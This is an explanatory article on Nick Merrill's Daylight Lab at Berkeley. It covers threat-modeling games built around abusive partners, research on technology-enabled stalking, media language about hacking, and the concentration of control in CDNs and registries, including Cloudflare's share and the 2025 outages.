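# Nick Merrill and the Daylight Lab: security research for the public interest

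## What the Daylight Lab is and whom it wants security to serve

The Daylight Lab is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies whom digital security work protects, whom it misses, and who controls the systems everyone depends on. Nick Merrill, who came to security from hobbyist programming, was running it by 2020. Most of its work concerns ways of spotting threats that security teams overlook, power over the internet's basic services, and bias in machine learning, which Merrill considers a security problem.

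The lab is part of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American grant-maker, funded the Center's start with $15 million over 60 months, according to its *UC Berkeley* grant record, dated 20 November 2014. Hewlett wanted computer scientists to work with people from law, public policy, engineering and the School of Information on scenarios, meaning worked-out stories about how security might change. It also hoped to "add diversity to the cybersecurity conversation." In its 2020 annual report, the Center described part of its work as "expanding who participates in — and has access to — cybersecurity." The Daylight Lab fits these aims well because it asks who does security, and for whom.

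### The lab's history and its director

The lab existed by 19 November 2019, when Security Systems News ran an article by Ginger Hill, *What images and color(s) represent the word 'cybersecurity'?* The article was about pictures that the group, then called the "Daylight Security Research Lab", had collected from Google searches every week for two years, so that project began in 2017 or earlier, possibly before the lab had a name. The lab's research on internet fragmentation, the division of the global internet into parts that connect only selectively, is probably newer. Merrill (2020) wrote in *Understanding The 'Splinternet'* that the lab had spent "over a year" measuring fragmentation.

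The lab's funding is harder to trace than the Center's. In June 2021 Merrill told the podcast of the security company Synack that the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, had funded some of the work on centralization. The Center's list of supporters for 2020 includes the Internet Society, Hewlett, Facebook, Microsoft, McAfee, T-Mobile and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Those gifts went to the Center, and its annual report does not list a separate share for Merrill's group. Facebook's support is still relevant because Merrill's biographies name the company, now Meta, as a user of the lab's methods.

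It is unclear whether the lab is still running. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's 2020 report names the lab as the maker of MLFailures, a set of teaching materials on bias in algorithms. The Center's *2022 Annual Report* still promotes MLFailures but credits the Center without mentioning the lab. Its *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* lists a law journal article by Merrill and the legal scholar Tejas Narechania, again without the lab's name. The Center itself was still raising money, and the Hewlett Foundation gave it another $300,000 in May 2023.

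Merrill's biographies don't settle whether he still directs the lab. The Center called him a post-doctoral researcher in 2020, and he signed *Fight for Control Threatens to Destabilize and Fragment the Internet* (2021) as a research fellow. Later biographies disagree. The *Nick Merrill* pages at Tech Policy Press and the World Economic Forum both say, in the present tense, that he directs the lab. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Nick Merrill* page lists him as a non-resident fellow of the Center, which usually means an affiliation without a regular post. Synack's page for the podcast says he directed the lab "at the time of recording." The biographies are undated, but the first three mention the 2023 law article or the journal that published it, so they were probably written no earlier than that year. Merrill may have given up the post at some point and some of the biographies not been updated,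 but this is a guess.

Merrill told Synack that before he entered academic security, he belonged to a community of programmers in Oakland who applied the Unix philosophy (roughly, write small tools that each do one job, then combine them) to JavaScript and called themselves hackers in the old sense of tinkerers. He then took a PhD at Berkeley, in information systems and management according to Vega Economics' *Nick Merrill* page, with a dissertation on why people believe that computers can read their minds. People worried about brain scanners, which cannot tell what anyone is thinking. They worried much less about GPS, although Merrill said that location traces alone can reveal clinical depression with fairly high confidence. Many designers and engineers had grown up on science fiction, and they too believed in mind-reading machines and wanted to build them. Merrill saw this gap between what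 people fear and what computers can do as a security problem in itself, because people who misjudge the threats will guard against the wrong ones.

During his PhD, Merrill also learned science and technology studies (STS), which examines how social and political circumstances shape science and technology. The example he gave Synack was Einstein, who resisted quantum mechanics because he did not want to believe that God plays dice. An STS scholar would treat that conviction as part of how physics developed. Merrill thought nobody was looking at security this way and that the field was ripe for it.

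### Who does security, and what they miss

In 2021, Merrill said that the people who work in security are hackers, people from the military, and career professionals in industry. Each group has its own "weird mix of blind spots", he said, and there may be threats that none of them catch.

The effect of a blind spot is easiest to see in a threat model, which is a statement of what a team wants to protect, from whom, and how an attacker might go about it. A team that imagines a thief in another country breaking into an online account will ask for a password, flag logins from unfamiliar devices, and perhaps add a security question about a childhood pet. These measures make sense against the thief but are nearly useless against the user's violent husband, who knows the pet's name, has handled the phone, and may have set up the account himself.

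Merrill's main evidence comes from Diana Freed, a colleague at Cornell, who studied women in domestic violence shelters and found that abusers had used technology to stalk or harass many of them. By Merrill's account, the abusers were exploiting real weaknesses that companies' security teams had systematically missed because "security tends to focus on anonymous attackers who don't know their victim." Survivors of domestic abuse are an at-risk group, meaning that they face more or different digital threats than the typical user. The women in Freed's studies faced different threats, so stronger defenses against strangers would have done little for them.

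This is good evidence that a whole field can share a wrong assumption, but weaker evidence that the assumption came from who works in the field. Plenty of engineers know someone with an abusive partner, and they might have caught the problem with a better checklist, without any change of staff. Merrill's position seems to lie between these two explanations. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of studies that use imagined situations to think about technology, describes a role-playing game that Merrill published in 2020 to help software developers identify threats. It quotes his view that "threat identification is a socially-situated practice." On that view, the threats a team thinks of depend on who takes part and what they are doing, and an organization can change either.

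Merrill told Synack that, in his experience, students from disadvantaged backgrounds do not think security matters to them because it "protects rich people and their money." He agreed that this had been true in the past, but he expected security to protect people at the margins of society in the future. He wanted to draw those students into the field, partly to make the workforce more diverse and partly because he thought they would help bring that protection about.

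This is too sweeping as history, and Merrill gave no figures for it. A patched browser protects rich and poor users alike. But the claim about money points to a different problem from the claim about blind spots, and to a different solution. If a security team misses stalking because nobody thinks of it, a better exercise might fix that. But if the team already knows about stalking, and the company spends its budget on payment fraud because fraud costs it money while stalking mostly harms the victim, no exercise will help much unless who pays or who decides also changes.

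In 2021 Merrill mostly described the lab's work in terms of blind spots. He said he did not want to be "finger wagging" at software developers, and that the lab produced security practices and clearer advice to policymakers. His research on who controls the internet fits better with the worry about money and power.

### Which public, and what interest

Merrill's stated aims have also varied. In 2020 he described his research as identifying potential harms of technology and helping others do the same. Dark Reading's *Nick Merrill* page describes him as working toward "meaningful, binding, and inclusive popular control over the internet." According to Tech Policy Press, he studies how "corporate and state power tangle" in technical infrastructure and how this limits people's lives. His Scholars Strategy Network biography emphasizes ownership of the internet's infrastructure and its fragility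 in wartime. Vega Economics, which lists him as an expert for hire, mentions his experience helping organizations "practice cybersecurity effectively."

These aims differ, though some of the variation is just Merrill describing himself to different audiences. A scholar can study how companies and states hold power over the internet without a view on who ought to hold it. Popular control is a political goal, and "binding" makes it a demanding one because it implies that users could overrule a company, not merely send it comments. In *This internet, on the ground*, Merrill (2021) openly took the political side and complained that there is no "popular governance" over the services that determine what everyone can reach. When a student asked about extremist groups that hide on the messaging app Telegram, he replied that the student was asking about securitization, while he was asking "who gets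 to do securitization."

So "security for the public interest" could mean protecting people whom security has neglected, or it could mean giving people a say in how security works. Either can happen without the other. A company could protect abuse survivors well without consulting anybody, and a town that votes on the rules of its own network could vote to neglect a minority. Another student raised a similar worry with Merrill, asking whether community-run internets would harden divisions of caste, race and religion in a country like India. Merrill called it the key question in all of politics and said he did not know the answer.

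The Center uses the phrase more narrowly. Its 2022 report defines "public interest cybersecurity" as the effort to help organizations below the "cyber poverty line", such as small hospitals, community non-profits and local governments. The Center's Citizen Clinic, where students help such organizations for free, clearly fits this definition. Most of the Daylight Lab's work does not, because the lab makes methods, measurements and teaching materials that others have to bring to the people who need them.

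### Meta, CISA and Taiwan's digital ministry

According to Merrill's biographies, some large organizations have used the lab's threat identification techniques. Tech Policy Press lists the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, and Meta. The World Economic Forum page repeats that sentence word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation. Dark Reading lists CISA and Meta as having adopted Merrill's processes but doesn't mention Taiwan. People usually supply their own text for pages like these. None of the biographies gives a date, an office or the name of a technique, and "used" could mean anything from a permanent step in Meta's product reviews to a single afternoon's workshop.

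There is decent evidence that these organizations had contact with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Facebook gave the Center money in 2020. According to the Center, in 2023 Meta was a partner in its project on the future of security, CISA's director Jen Easterly gave a keynote at its summit on defending community organizations, and the Center held a conference on the cyber defense of Taiwan. These contacts make the claim of adoption more believable, because they gave people from these organizations chances to hear about the lab's methods, but they don't show that anyone adopted them. CISA's *Mitigating Cyber Threats with Limited Resources* (2024) is guidance for civil society groups, so the agency does write for people Merrill worries about, but that isn't evidence that it adopted his techniques. The claim of adoption is best read as Merrill's own.

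Merrill argued in 2021 that people make security decisions all day, mostly by accepting default settings, and that designers often give them bad defaults. An abuse survivor cannot redesign a messaging app, but whoever picks the defaults at Meta decides for far more people than any clinic could reach. A method that gets Meta's designers to consider violent partners as well as distant thieves could therefore do a lot of good. A government agency has similar reach through the advice it publishes.

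For the exercise to help, though, the team has to find a threat it would otherwise have missed, somebody with a budget has to act on it, and the change has to make people safer rather than just push the abuser to another feature. The method also doesn't specify who deserves protection, so the organization running the exercise chooses whom to treat as the attacker. A company could use the same technique to prepare for journalists or union organizers, and a ministry could use it to prepare for protesters.

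Merrill's private work raises the same issue. Vega Economics identifies him as founder and managing consultant of the firm Broad Daylight, and Dark Reading lists the US Postal Service, congressional aides, executive branch officials and "large consulting firms" among those he has advised. He is also a founding member of DAO DAO, a digital cooperative that makes tools for worker-owned co-ops. Selling advice isn't improper, and clients may take advice more seriously when they have paid for it. But a client normally buys protection for itself, and if it keeps the results private, outsiders can't tell whether anyone else benefited.

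A researcher could look for evidence of a public benefit by giving the same product to two similar teams, letting only one use the lab's method, and comparing how many threats to at-risk users each team finds. Meta could also publish a change it made because of the exercise. The best evidence would be reports from shelters on whether a particular kind of stalking became rarer afterwards, although abusers switch tools and few shelters can spare staff to count cases. A list of prominent users is much weaker evidence. It suggests that powerful organizations found the methods useful, but by Merrill's own account of the field's history, security work has long been useful to such organizations.

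## Finding threats that security teams miss, and describing them to the public

Freed's research on abusive partners, Merrill's main example of a threat that security teams missed, is not the Daylight Lab's own work. Freed, Palmer and colleagues, in *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), drew on 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and on interviews with 50 professionals who serve them, including case workers, lawyers and police officers. They recruited everyone through New York City's five Family Justice Centers, which connect survivors with housing, legal and financial help. (Merrill described the women as living in shelters, but only nine of these 39 did.)

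Most of what the abusers did took little technical skill. Twenty participants said that abusers bought and paid for victims' devices, and 27 said that abusers controlled victims' accounts, often through a shared family phone plan. The researchers heard 47 reports of abusers tracking victims through location services, including apps for finding lost phones or friends. Twenty-six participants said that abusers could "hack" into accounts, which often meant guessing a password or answering the security questions.

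Freed and colleagues call this attacker a "UI-bound adversary," someone who logs in as a legitimate user and does harm through the ordinary buttons and menus. One case manager told them about an abuser who had taken over a woman's Facebook account. The account used two-factor authentication, which asks for a code as well as a password and is standard advice against thieves. The codes went to a phone number he held, so she could not get back in.

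The study provides strong evidence that these attacks happen, but only weak evidence of how common they are. All the survivors were women who had reached a center that offers help, and most had left the relationship. The counts also combine survivors with professionals who had seen many clients, so 26 out of 89 can't be read as a rate.

The researchers also did not study companies' security teams. Merrill's explanation, that the teams pictured an anonymous attacker, is an inference from the defenses they built, but it is plausible, and Freed and colleagues largely share it. Bellini, who studies programs for abusive partners, describes a slightly different mistake. People who design tools against phishing and fraud mostly have in mind an attacker who wants money, and they can overlook one who wants control. A team could correct the mistake Merrill describes and still make this one if it imagined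 a husband who knows every password but assumed he would use them only to take money.

Some people in the industry did know about the problem. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017), a study listed on Google's research site, divided survivors' use of technology into three phases (physical control, escape and life apart) so that technology makers could consider each. By 2021, when Merrill told the story, the difficulty at a company like Google may have been applying this research to its products.

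### A role-playing game with a former partner in it

The lab's remedy was Adversary Personas, a role-playing exercise with a deck of cards in which developers, in industry teams of 2 to 10 people, play the attacker. An adversary persona is a description of an imagined attacker with needs and resources. The *Adversary Personas* page in the methods catalog of UXP2, a design research group, lists six steps. The team writes down what it wants to protect, identifies its adversaries, lists what they need, responds to those needs, and works out what resources they have, including unexpected ones. Then the players act as the adversaries and map out what the adversaries want.

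Suppose five developers are building an app that lets friends and relatives see one another on a map. They want to protect each user's current location, past movements and contacts. They discuss who the adversary might be, and one suggests a criminal who breaks into the server. Another suggests a user's former partner, and they call the former partner Dan and the user Maya.

The criminal needs thousands of records to sell, while Dan needs to keep checking one to learn where Maya is tonight, whether she has gone to her sister's, and whether she realizes that he is watching. The team's first response is to let any user remove a contact. Then they consider Dan's resources. He set up the family account, pays the phone bill, and knows Maya's passcode, and their son has a tablet that is still logged in. The tablet is realistic, since Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which abusers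 gave devices to children. If the abuser has a legal right to contact the child, the mother may have no right to take the device away.

In the final step, one developer plays Dan and another plays Maya. Maya removes Dan from her contacts, and the app notifies him that she has stopped sharing her location. Within a minute, he calls to ask why. The notice was meant as a courtesy, so nobody had listed it as a vulnerability.

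A team that pictured only the criminal would probably have been satisfied with the middle column of this table.

| Defense | Against a stranger | Against Dan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong password | Hard to guess | Maya told him, or he chose it |
| Code sent by text message | The stranger doesn't have her phone | The code may go to his number |
| Alert about a new device | Reveals the break-in | His phone is already on the account |
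| Encryption | Stops eavesdropping | He is an approved viewer |

The problem is harder to fix than to find. The app could drop the notice and show Dan an old location, but this would also mislead a parent looking for a lost child. It could remind Maya every week who can see her location, which helps unless Dan reads her phone. Cutting off Dan's access might also be dangerous for Maya. An attorney told Freed and colleagues about a client who put up with harassment because she feared that reporting it would put her in more danger. Players can guess at such dilemmas, but they can't learn from the game how many users face each one or what those users would choose.

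Card decks for prompting engineers already existed. The University of Washington's *Security Cards Information Sheet* (2013) lists four questions: what human assets an attack could affect, who might attack and why, with what resources, and how. That deck has 42 cards, according to Shostack + Associates' *Tabletop Security Games + Cards*, a catalog of dozens of security games and decks. Adversary Personas covers much of the same ground on motives and resources. It mainly adds acting, which can turn a list of worries into a sequence of moves. In the invented example, the problem with the notice appears only once somebody makes a move.

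*Security Fictions* (Merrill, 2020) connects this kind of play to speculative design, in which designers invent objects or stories for people to argue about. *Expanding Modes of Reflection in Design Futuring*, which Merrill co-wrote with Kozubaev, Elsden and others, describes speculative design as one of several ways to re-envision the future and explore alternatives. The summary in UXP2's *Security Fictions* describes a team of seven who learn the rules, play through three scenarios about impersonation, stalking and political profiling, and then discuss how they resolved them.

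One small group playing three scenarios cannot show that the players found more threats than they would have with a checklist.

### Do such exercises find more threats?

No published experiment seems to have compared either of Merrill's games with an ordinary threat modeling session. The gap extended beyond the lab. In *Putting Security on the Table* (2022), Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues were still proposing a way to measure what security games do for developers. Merrill's biographies report adoption by companies such as Meta, but that wouldn't show whether the games work better than an ordinary session.

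The best related evidence comes from a classroom experiment with a written prompt. In *A Scalable Inclusive Security Intervention to Center Marginalized & Vulnerable Populations*, Sim, Hugenberg and colleagues (2023) had computer science students build a threat model for an augmented reality headset, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. They ran the experiment in two successive courses, with 117 students and then 108. Each student did the exercise twice. Before the second attempt, some read only that people often come up with different answers when they reconsider a question. Others read that designers tend to build for a default user, with examples such as crash test dummies shaped like adult men, and were then asked to think about people whom engineers might not normally consider.

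In the first course, 50.9% of the students who read about default users identified at least one marginalized or vulnerable group, compared with 15.6% of the others. In the second course, the figures were 36.5% and 2.2%. These are large effects for a short text. The researchers assigned whole lab sections, four per course, instead of individual students, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

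The breakdown is less encouraging for Merrill's example, abused partners, whom students mostly still overlooked. In the first course, the share of prompted students who mentioned children or others unable to consent rose from 2% to 34%. Mentions of people with stigmatized identities, chiefly disabilities, rose from 4% to 19%. Mentions of people who face hate, harassment or abuse rose only from 6% to 9%, and in the second course from 2% to 3%. A general reminder to think of overlooked people apparently made students think of some of them, perhaps those the examples brought to mind (one example was about parents and children sharing a phone).

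Merrill's stalking scenario avoids this problem by writing the stalker into the script. That should work better for stalking, but some of the credit then belongs to whoever knew to include one. It also gives little evidence of whether the players would spot a threat that nobody has written down.

In *Vision*, Loureiro-Koechlin, Córdoba-Pachón and colleagues (2022) tried using science fiction to find unscripted threats. They cite Merrill's workshop as one of the few earlier efforts of this kind. They gave graduate students with software experience a description of GeneVault, an imaginary health app that analyzes users' genomes. The students listed threats for 20 minutes, then had three more 20-minute sessions, each built around a one-page story about the app. They identified problems that four security experts had not mentioned, such as bias against older people, but missed some that the experts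 had listed, including vulnerabilities in the code and insiders who abuse their access.

Each story came with extra time, and no group got the extra time without the stories, so the time may explain most of the new ideas. Many of these ideas were also broad social worries that someone would still have to turn into problems a developer could fix. The researchers thought companies wouldn't prepare such stories because it took too much work.

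People keep using these methods anyway. In *Is It Real?* (2026), a study of attacks on mixed reality, the researchers ran speculative design workshops with 12 experts in security, mixed reality or human-computer interaction. They justified the choice by saying that such workshops had "proven effective" at finding threats. The workshops do produce scenarios, but the same 12 experts might have produced just as many without the design exercises. Superbloom's *Making Threat Modeling Human* describes using unwelcome personas and "Disaster Games" to test Bitpart, a secure communications platform for journalists and activists. One lesson, which a list of attackers would probably not have revealed, was that the design had to allow for stress and burnout among the people who look after the system.

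### What developers cannot make up

Even if a game did help developers find more threats, Sim and colleagues say developers would still have to talk to the people at risk. Their own prompt worked, but they consider including those people in the design process "integral" to understanding their needs.

Freed's interviews support them. Abusers posted threats in code that only the victim would recognize, and new girlfriends sent threats on an abuser's behalf. Some abusers placed fake sex ads with the victim's address, and more than 25 people a night rang one woman's doorbell. A clever player might invent one of these threats, but seems less likely to guess how common each one is. Forty-nine of the 89 participants brought up harassment on social media, while the researchers heard of only three cases of confirmed spyware, the threat a group of engineers might well have considered first.

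Consultation has drawbacks too. In *Cybersecurity Workers Need to Learn From Victims*, Selinger and Cahn describe a security training where some feared that realistic examples of stalking would distress the clients, although staff insisted that the examples were necessary. Reviewing every small change to an app would also take too much of survivors' time. A sensible compromise would be to base the personas on studies like Freed's, use the game for routine design choices, and take the proposed fixes to survivors or their advocates before release. The last step matters most for something like Maya's notice, where a fix that looks safe to the developers could get somebody hurt.

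### Words and pictures

The lab also wanted the public to understand threats better, and Merrill thought the word "hack" made that harder. In "Don't Call It a Hack", he urged journalists to write "cyberattack", "compromise" or "data breach" instead, and to call the people responsible criminals or spies. In the 2021 Synack podcast interview, *I would nationalize Cloudflare*, he said that "hacker" had so many meanings that it had become useless for describing what happens in security. More specific words would help newspaper readers reason about these events.

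Freed's research gives him some support, although he didn't make the connection in the interview. *Is my phone hacked?*, a field study by Freed, Havron and colleagues of computer security help for survivors, has the word "hacked" in its title. For a survivor, the remedy depends on the cause. A guessed password calls for a new password, a shared phone plan for a separate account, and spyware perhaps for a new phone. In the 2018 study, 15 participants suspected that an abuser had put something on a device. None had used a tool that could find it, so they may have been right, but some could have been looking for spyware when the abuser was reading a shared account.

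Merrill said that news coverage changed over time. In 2021, attackers hit the Colonial Pipeline fuel company with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. He saw major outlets use words like "ransomware" and "cybercriminal" where they might once have said that someone had hacked the pipeline.

He may well be right about the words, but he gave no count of them, and there are simpler explanations than his appeal. Ransomware had become common, and reporters who cover a ransomware attack are likely to call it one. They also quote companies and investigators, who use such terms in their statements. To credit the appeal, someone would have to compare outlets that received it with similar outlets that didn't, before and after, on the same kind of attack. The advice also has a drawback, because on the first day of a breach a reporter often doesn't know whether the intruder was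 a criminal, a spy or a bored teenager, and "hacker" at least covers all three.

Merrill made a similar argument about pictures. In 2006, people mocked the US senator Ted Stevens for calling the internet a series of tubes. Merrill said Stevens picked tubes because *Wired* magazine had been full of them at about that time, with ones and zeros inside and see-through pipes joining cities. He thought such images give people, including lawmakers, a reference point for their thinking. He considered the usual image for cybersecurity, a man in a hoodie typing in a dark room, a very bad one.

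The Stevens story illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it. Stevens may never have opened *Wired*, and a better metaphor might not have changed his vote. The hoodie is the more interesting case because the man wearing it is a stranger. People who have learned from such pictures what an attacker looks like may not think of a husband holding his wife's phone, and neither may the developer who designs the phone's settings. If pictures work as Merrill believes, security teams and the public could have acquired the same blind spot from those pictures. Merrill did not go this far in the interview, and the idea would need testing.

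A 2019 article in Security Systems News covered the lab's weekly collection of Google images. The collection could show what people see when they search for cybersecurity and whether it changed over two years, but not how the images affect them. To test that, a researcher would have to show different images to different people and then check, for instance, whether they review who has access to their accounts.

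Merrill's center also tried to supply better pictures of cybersecurity, through a contest that funds studio artists to make art about it. He reasoned that art might reach people because they choose to look at it, but he offered no evidence on whether the contest's art had led anyone to change a setting. An article from the University of New South Wales, *Cyber security education is facing a fundamental challenge* (2025), describes a more participatory version of the idea. Local residents went on walking tours past real and fictional connected devices, guessed what the boxes on lamp posts were for, and argued over who controlled the data. The organizers revealed which devices were real only at the end.

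## Who controls the internet's critical services

Merrill uses the term "control point", which he took from the computer scientist David Clark, for a service whose operator can decide what others reach on the internet. A home internet provider such as Comcast can decide this only for its own customers. In *This internet, on the ground*, from December 2021, Merrill looked for organizations that can decide it for everyone. He and the Internet Society identified six kinds, and he described three at length: domain registries, certificate authorities and content distribution networks (CDNs).

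### One visit to a website

Suppose a woman types the .org domain name of a women's shelter into her phone. Computers find one another by number, so the phone first looks up the number for that name. The shelter bought the name from a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy, which entered it with the registry that keeps the master list of .org names. If the registry gives the name to someone else, the shelter's site keeps running, but visitors who know it only by name can't find it.

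The US government already uses this power. By Merrill's count, its immigration and customs agency has seized 1.2 million websites under Operation In Our Sites, mostly over copyright, by serving court orders on registrars and registries. In June 2021 the government seized an Iranian news site that it accused of spreading disinformation. Merrill found that 66.3% of the world's websites had names under registries based in the United States, as did 80% of the fifty most popular. If the shelter chose an ending run by another country, such as Canada's .ca, that country's courts would have the same power over it.

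Next, the phone checks the site's certificate, which shows that the phone has reached the real site and lets the two encrypt what they exchange. A certificate authority issued it and can revoke it at any time. If the authority does so, the woman may see a full-page warning that attackers might be trying to steal her information. If she already fears that her husband is watching her phone, she probably won't continue to the site.

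Merrill had "a strong hunch" that the US government would one day use court orders to get certificates revoked, but he had no case to point to. Revocation is a weaker form of control than the registry's. The shelter could get a new certificate from another authority, often within minutes, and not all browsers reliably check for revoked ones. To block the site permanently, a government would need every authority to refuse it a certificate, or the help of the big browser makers, most of them American, who decide which authorities to trust.

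The page probably comes from a content delivery network (CDN), a company's network of servers that sits between users and websites. It stores copies of content near users so that pages load faster, and it blocks attacks. The most common attack is a flood of requests from thousands of hijacked computers, which a small site can't tell apart from real visitors. A CDN that handles traffic for many sites can recognize the hijacked computers from their earlier attacks on other sites.

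A CDN can also drop a customer. In 2022 Cloudflare, the largest CDN by number of websites, stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organized stalking and harassment campaigns. The forum then faced nearly constant attacks. In comments to the US Federal Trade Commission, Merrill and Narechania (2023) said they thought Cloudflare had made the right decision, but they worried about who might own the company later and which sites the new owners would drop.

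Kiwi Farms could still look for another CDN, but a site that has lost its domain name to a court order doesn't have that option. Losing a CDN does the most harm when someone wants to knock the site offline, which may well be true for a women's shelter.

CDNs can screen individual visitors too. People who use Tor, a browser that hides who and where they are, must repeatedly solve puzzles to prove they are human. Some automated systems treat all traffic from countries like Ghana as suspicious. Merrill and Narechania explain that a shop that gets many attacks and few sales from Ghana has a financial reason to block the whole country, even though honest Ghanaians lose access. Of the powers over the internet that Merrill describes, this one is closest to the lab's concern with people whom security neglects, because the security measure itself harms them.

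In an article for The Conversation, Merrill estimated that US companies, nonprofits and agencies could together block 96% of the world's online content "in some capacity." That phrase presumably means that a site counts toward the 96% if any one American organization could hinder it at all. The organizations would have to act together, or under orders, to block most of that content.

### What Cloudflare has 80% of

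Merrill wrote in December 2021 that there were only fourteen CDNs, that Cloudflare had 80% of the market (81% elsewhere in the same paper), and that Fastly had 5%. These are shares of the CDN market, and Cloudflare did not carry 80% of the internet.

According to Merrill and Narechania, the lab computed such shares using data from W3Techs, a firm that surveys web technology. W3Techs requested pages from popular websites and recorded the numerical address that each packet of data came from, and the lab matched those addresses to known CDNs. The 2023 figures cover the 15 million most popular websites, but the market includes only the 23.6% that used a CDN. Cloudflare's share of that market was 75.6% in February 2023, or about 18% of all 15 million sites.

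| Date | Cloudflare's share | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | about 80% | Popular websites that use a CDN |
| February 2023 | 75.6% | The same, from a different list of sites |
| February 2023 | about 18% | All 15 million sites, with or without a CDN |
| 2026 | about 20% | Global web traffic |

The 2026 figure comes from a Washington Monthly white paper (2026) and measures something else, so the table can't show whether Cloudflare has grown. Even the drop from 80% to 75.6% may be due only to the change of list.

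The lab's survey counts a page with a million readers the same as a similar page with fifty, so a company's share of websites can differ greatly from its share of traffic. Akamai, an older CDN with large customers such as eBay, had 5.3% of the market by this method, yet it has reported delivering 15% to 30% of all web traffic. Merrill and Narechania write that "Akamai rules the top while Cloudflare rules the long tail." The survey also leaves out the private CDNs that Google, Netflix, Meta and Apple run for themselves.

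Still, the market they measured is extremely concentrated. The usual test is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The two shares from 2021 give

80² + 5² = 6,400 + 25 = 6,425.

The other twelve CDNs could add at most 75 to this (3 × 5²), because they shared 15% of the market and none had more than the 5% held by Fastly, the second largest CDN. So the index was between 6,425 and 6,500. For 2023, Merrill and Narechania calculated 5,846. They used the 2010 US merger guidelines, which classed any market above 2,500 as highly concentrated. The government lowered that threshold to 1,800 in December 2023.

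Rounding error couldn't plausibly bring the index near either threshold, but redefining the market might. Counting traffic instead of websites, or including Google's and Netflix's private networks, would lower the index, perhaps by a lot. Merrill and Narechania accept that a full analysis would have to deal with market definition. But the market is concentrated among popular sites too. Of the 10,000 most popular, 99.9% used a CDN, and Cloudflare, Fastly and Amazon served 95.6% of that market.

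### What regulators assumed

*Inside the Internet* (Merrill and Narechania, 2023), the published version of the law article, challenges American policy's reliance on an older picture of the internet. In that picture, a request went from the user's provider through one or more large carriers to the website's provider. The carriers competed and moved everyone's data regardless of what it was. The Federal Communications Commission relied on this picture in 2010, 2015 and 2018, and in 2018 it cited CDNs as another source of competition.

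Merrill and Narechania reply that there are now two markets. Carriers still compete to move data, but most businesses also need a CDN to store and protect it, and they have few to choose from. Merrill and Narechania compare a carrier to the post office and a CDN to a company that also runs the warehouse and fills the orders. CDNs increasingly use their own private networks. They cite research showing that big cloud companies can reach 76% of the internet without the traditional carriers. In places they write as if 76% of traffic went this way, which doesn't follow, since a company can have a direct route to a network and send little traffic over it.

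They want CDNs to disclose where their data centers are, how these connect and roughly what they carry, so that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can plan for failures as emergency officials plan for floods. They also propose a "fair carriage" rule that would bar CDNs from discriminating by national origin and require them to carry lawful content, with some leeway for security.

Both proposals have a drawback. A public map of the internet's weak points would help attackers as well as planners, so CISA might have to keep the most useful parts secret, making the map less open than intended. The fair carriage rule's leeway for security could undo the rule in the case that motivates it, because a CDN that blocks Ghana already says it does so for security. The proposals leave such details open.

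### The 2021 warning and the outages of 2025

Merrill began his Conversation article by imagining credit cards failing, news sites going dark and people emptying cash machines, a meltdown he called "more likely than most people realize." His main example was a real but much milder outage on 8 June 2021, when an error at Fastly cut off Amazon, CNN, Reddit and the British government's website for about an hour. An error at a company with 5% of the market could affect so many sites because websites load parts from one another. A newspaper that has never dealt with Fastly may use a font stored there, and its page may not load without that font.

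Cloudflare has since had a large outage of its own. On 18 November 2025 a change to a database doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection system sends to machines across its network. The file exceeded a limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed. According to the company's report, engineers at first suspected an attack. The outage began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything was back to normal by 17:06. On 5 December Cloudflare made another faulty change while trying to protect its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in widely used web software. For about 25 minutes, the change disrupted about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

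Merrill was right that a failure at one CDN could break sites all over the world. The December case suggests that such failures are hard to prevent because a CDN has to send new defenses everywhere quickly to stop a fast-moving attack, and a mistake can spread just as quickly.

The meltdown didn't happen, though. Engineers restored service within hours, and there was no run on the cash machines. A skilled attacker would try to stop engineers from restoring service, so these accidents don't rule out something worse, but they don't show that it's likely.

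Another big failure that year began at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, on 20 October 2025. By Amazon's own account, a fault in the software that manages addresses for one of its databases in Northern Virginia set off disruptions that lasted most of a day. No CDN was at fault, so splitting up the CDNs would not have prevented the outage. Merrill's 2021 warning to Synack, to "forget even Amazon or AWS" as threats to the global internet and worry about CDNs, was too narrow.

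### Do countries that block alike stick together?

Governments without authority over a company like Cloudflare can still block websites inside their own borders. In *Web site blocking as a proxy of policy alignment*, Merrill and Weber (2021) collected data on which websites each country blocked, sorted the sites into categories such as gambling, drugs and politics, and compared every country with every other. According to Merrill, similarities in blocking were "strongly predictive" of which countries traded with each other and which had military alliances.

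This pattern has several possible causes. For example, two neighboring monarchies may block gambling because they share a religion, and be allies because they share an enemy. To separate the causes, a researcher could compare countries with the same religion and region, or track what a country blocks before and after it joins an alliance. The choice of websites to test also affects the results. *ICLab* (2019), which describes a system for monitoring censorship, reports that the categories a country seemed to censor most changed somewhat from one test list to another.

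Merrill concluded that there were already several internets, connecting selectively. In *Fragmentation & centralization*, slides for a meeting of internet engineers, Merrill went further and called fragmentation a response to "a U.S.-controlled internet." That may be part of Russia's motive for practicing disconnection. It can't fully explain China's actions, because China was already building its Great Firewall in March 2000, according to *The Splinternet Has Arrived* (Volpi Hiebert, 2026). Cloudflare didn't exist yet, and the desire to silence critics at home can be reason enough for a government to build a firewall.

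Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, is the best-known opponent of the idea that the internet is breaking up. According to Merrill, Mueller argues in his 2017 book that the internet will never fragment because a shared global network is too valuable to everyone. In the Internet Governance Project's *Hague keynote sovereignty in cyberspace* (2020), Mueller said that states competing for sovereignty online were threatening people's freedom to communicate, but that "there is no sovereignty to be had there."

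Much of this disagreement is about what to call fragmentation. Mueller has the better case if it means that networks can no longer exchange data at all, since even heavy censors keep most of their connections because they need them for trade. But the internet fragmented long ago if the word means that people in different countries can reach different things online.

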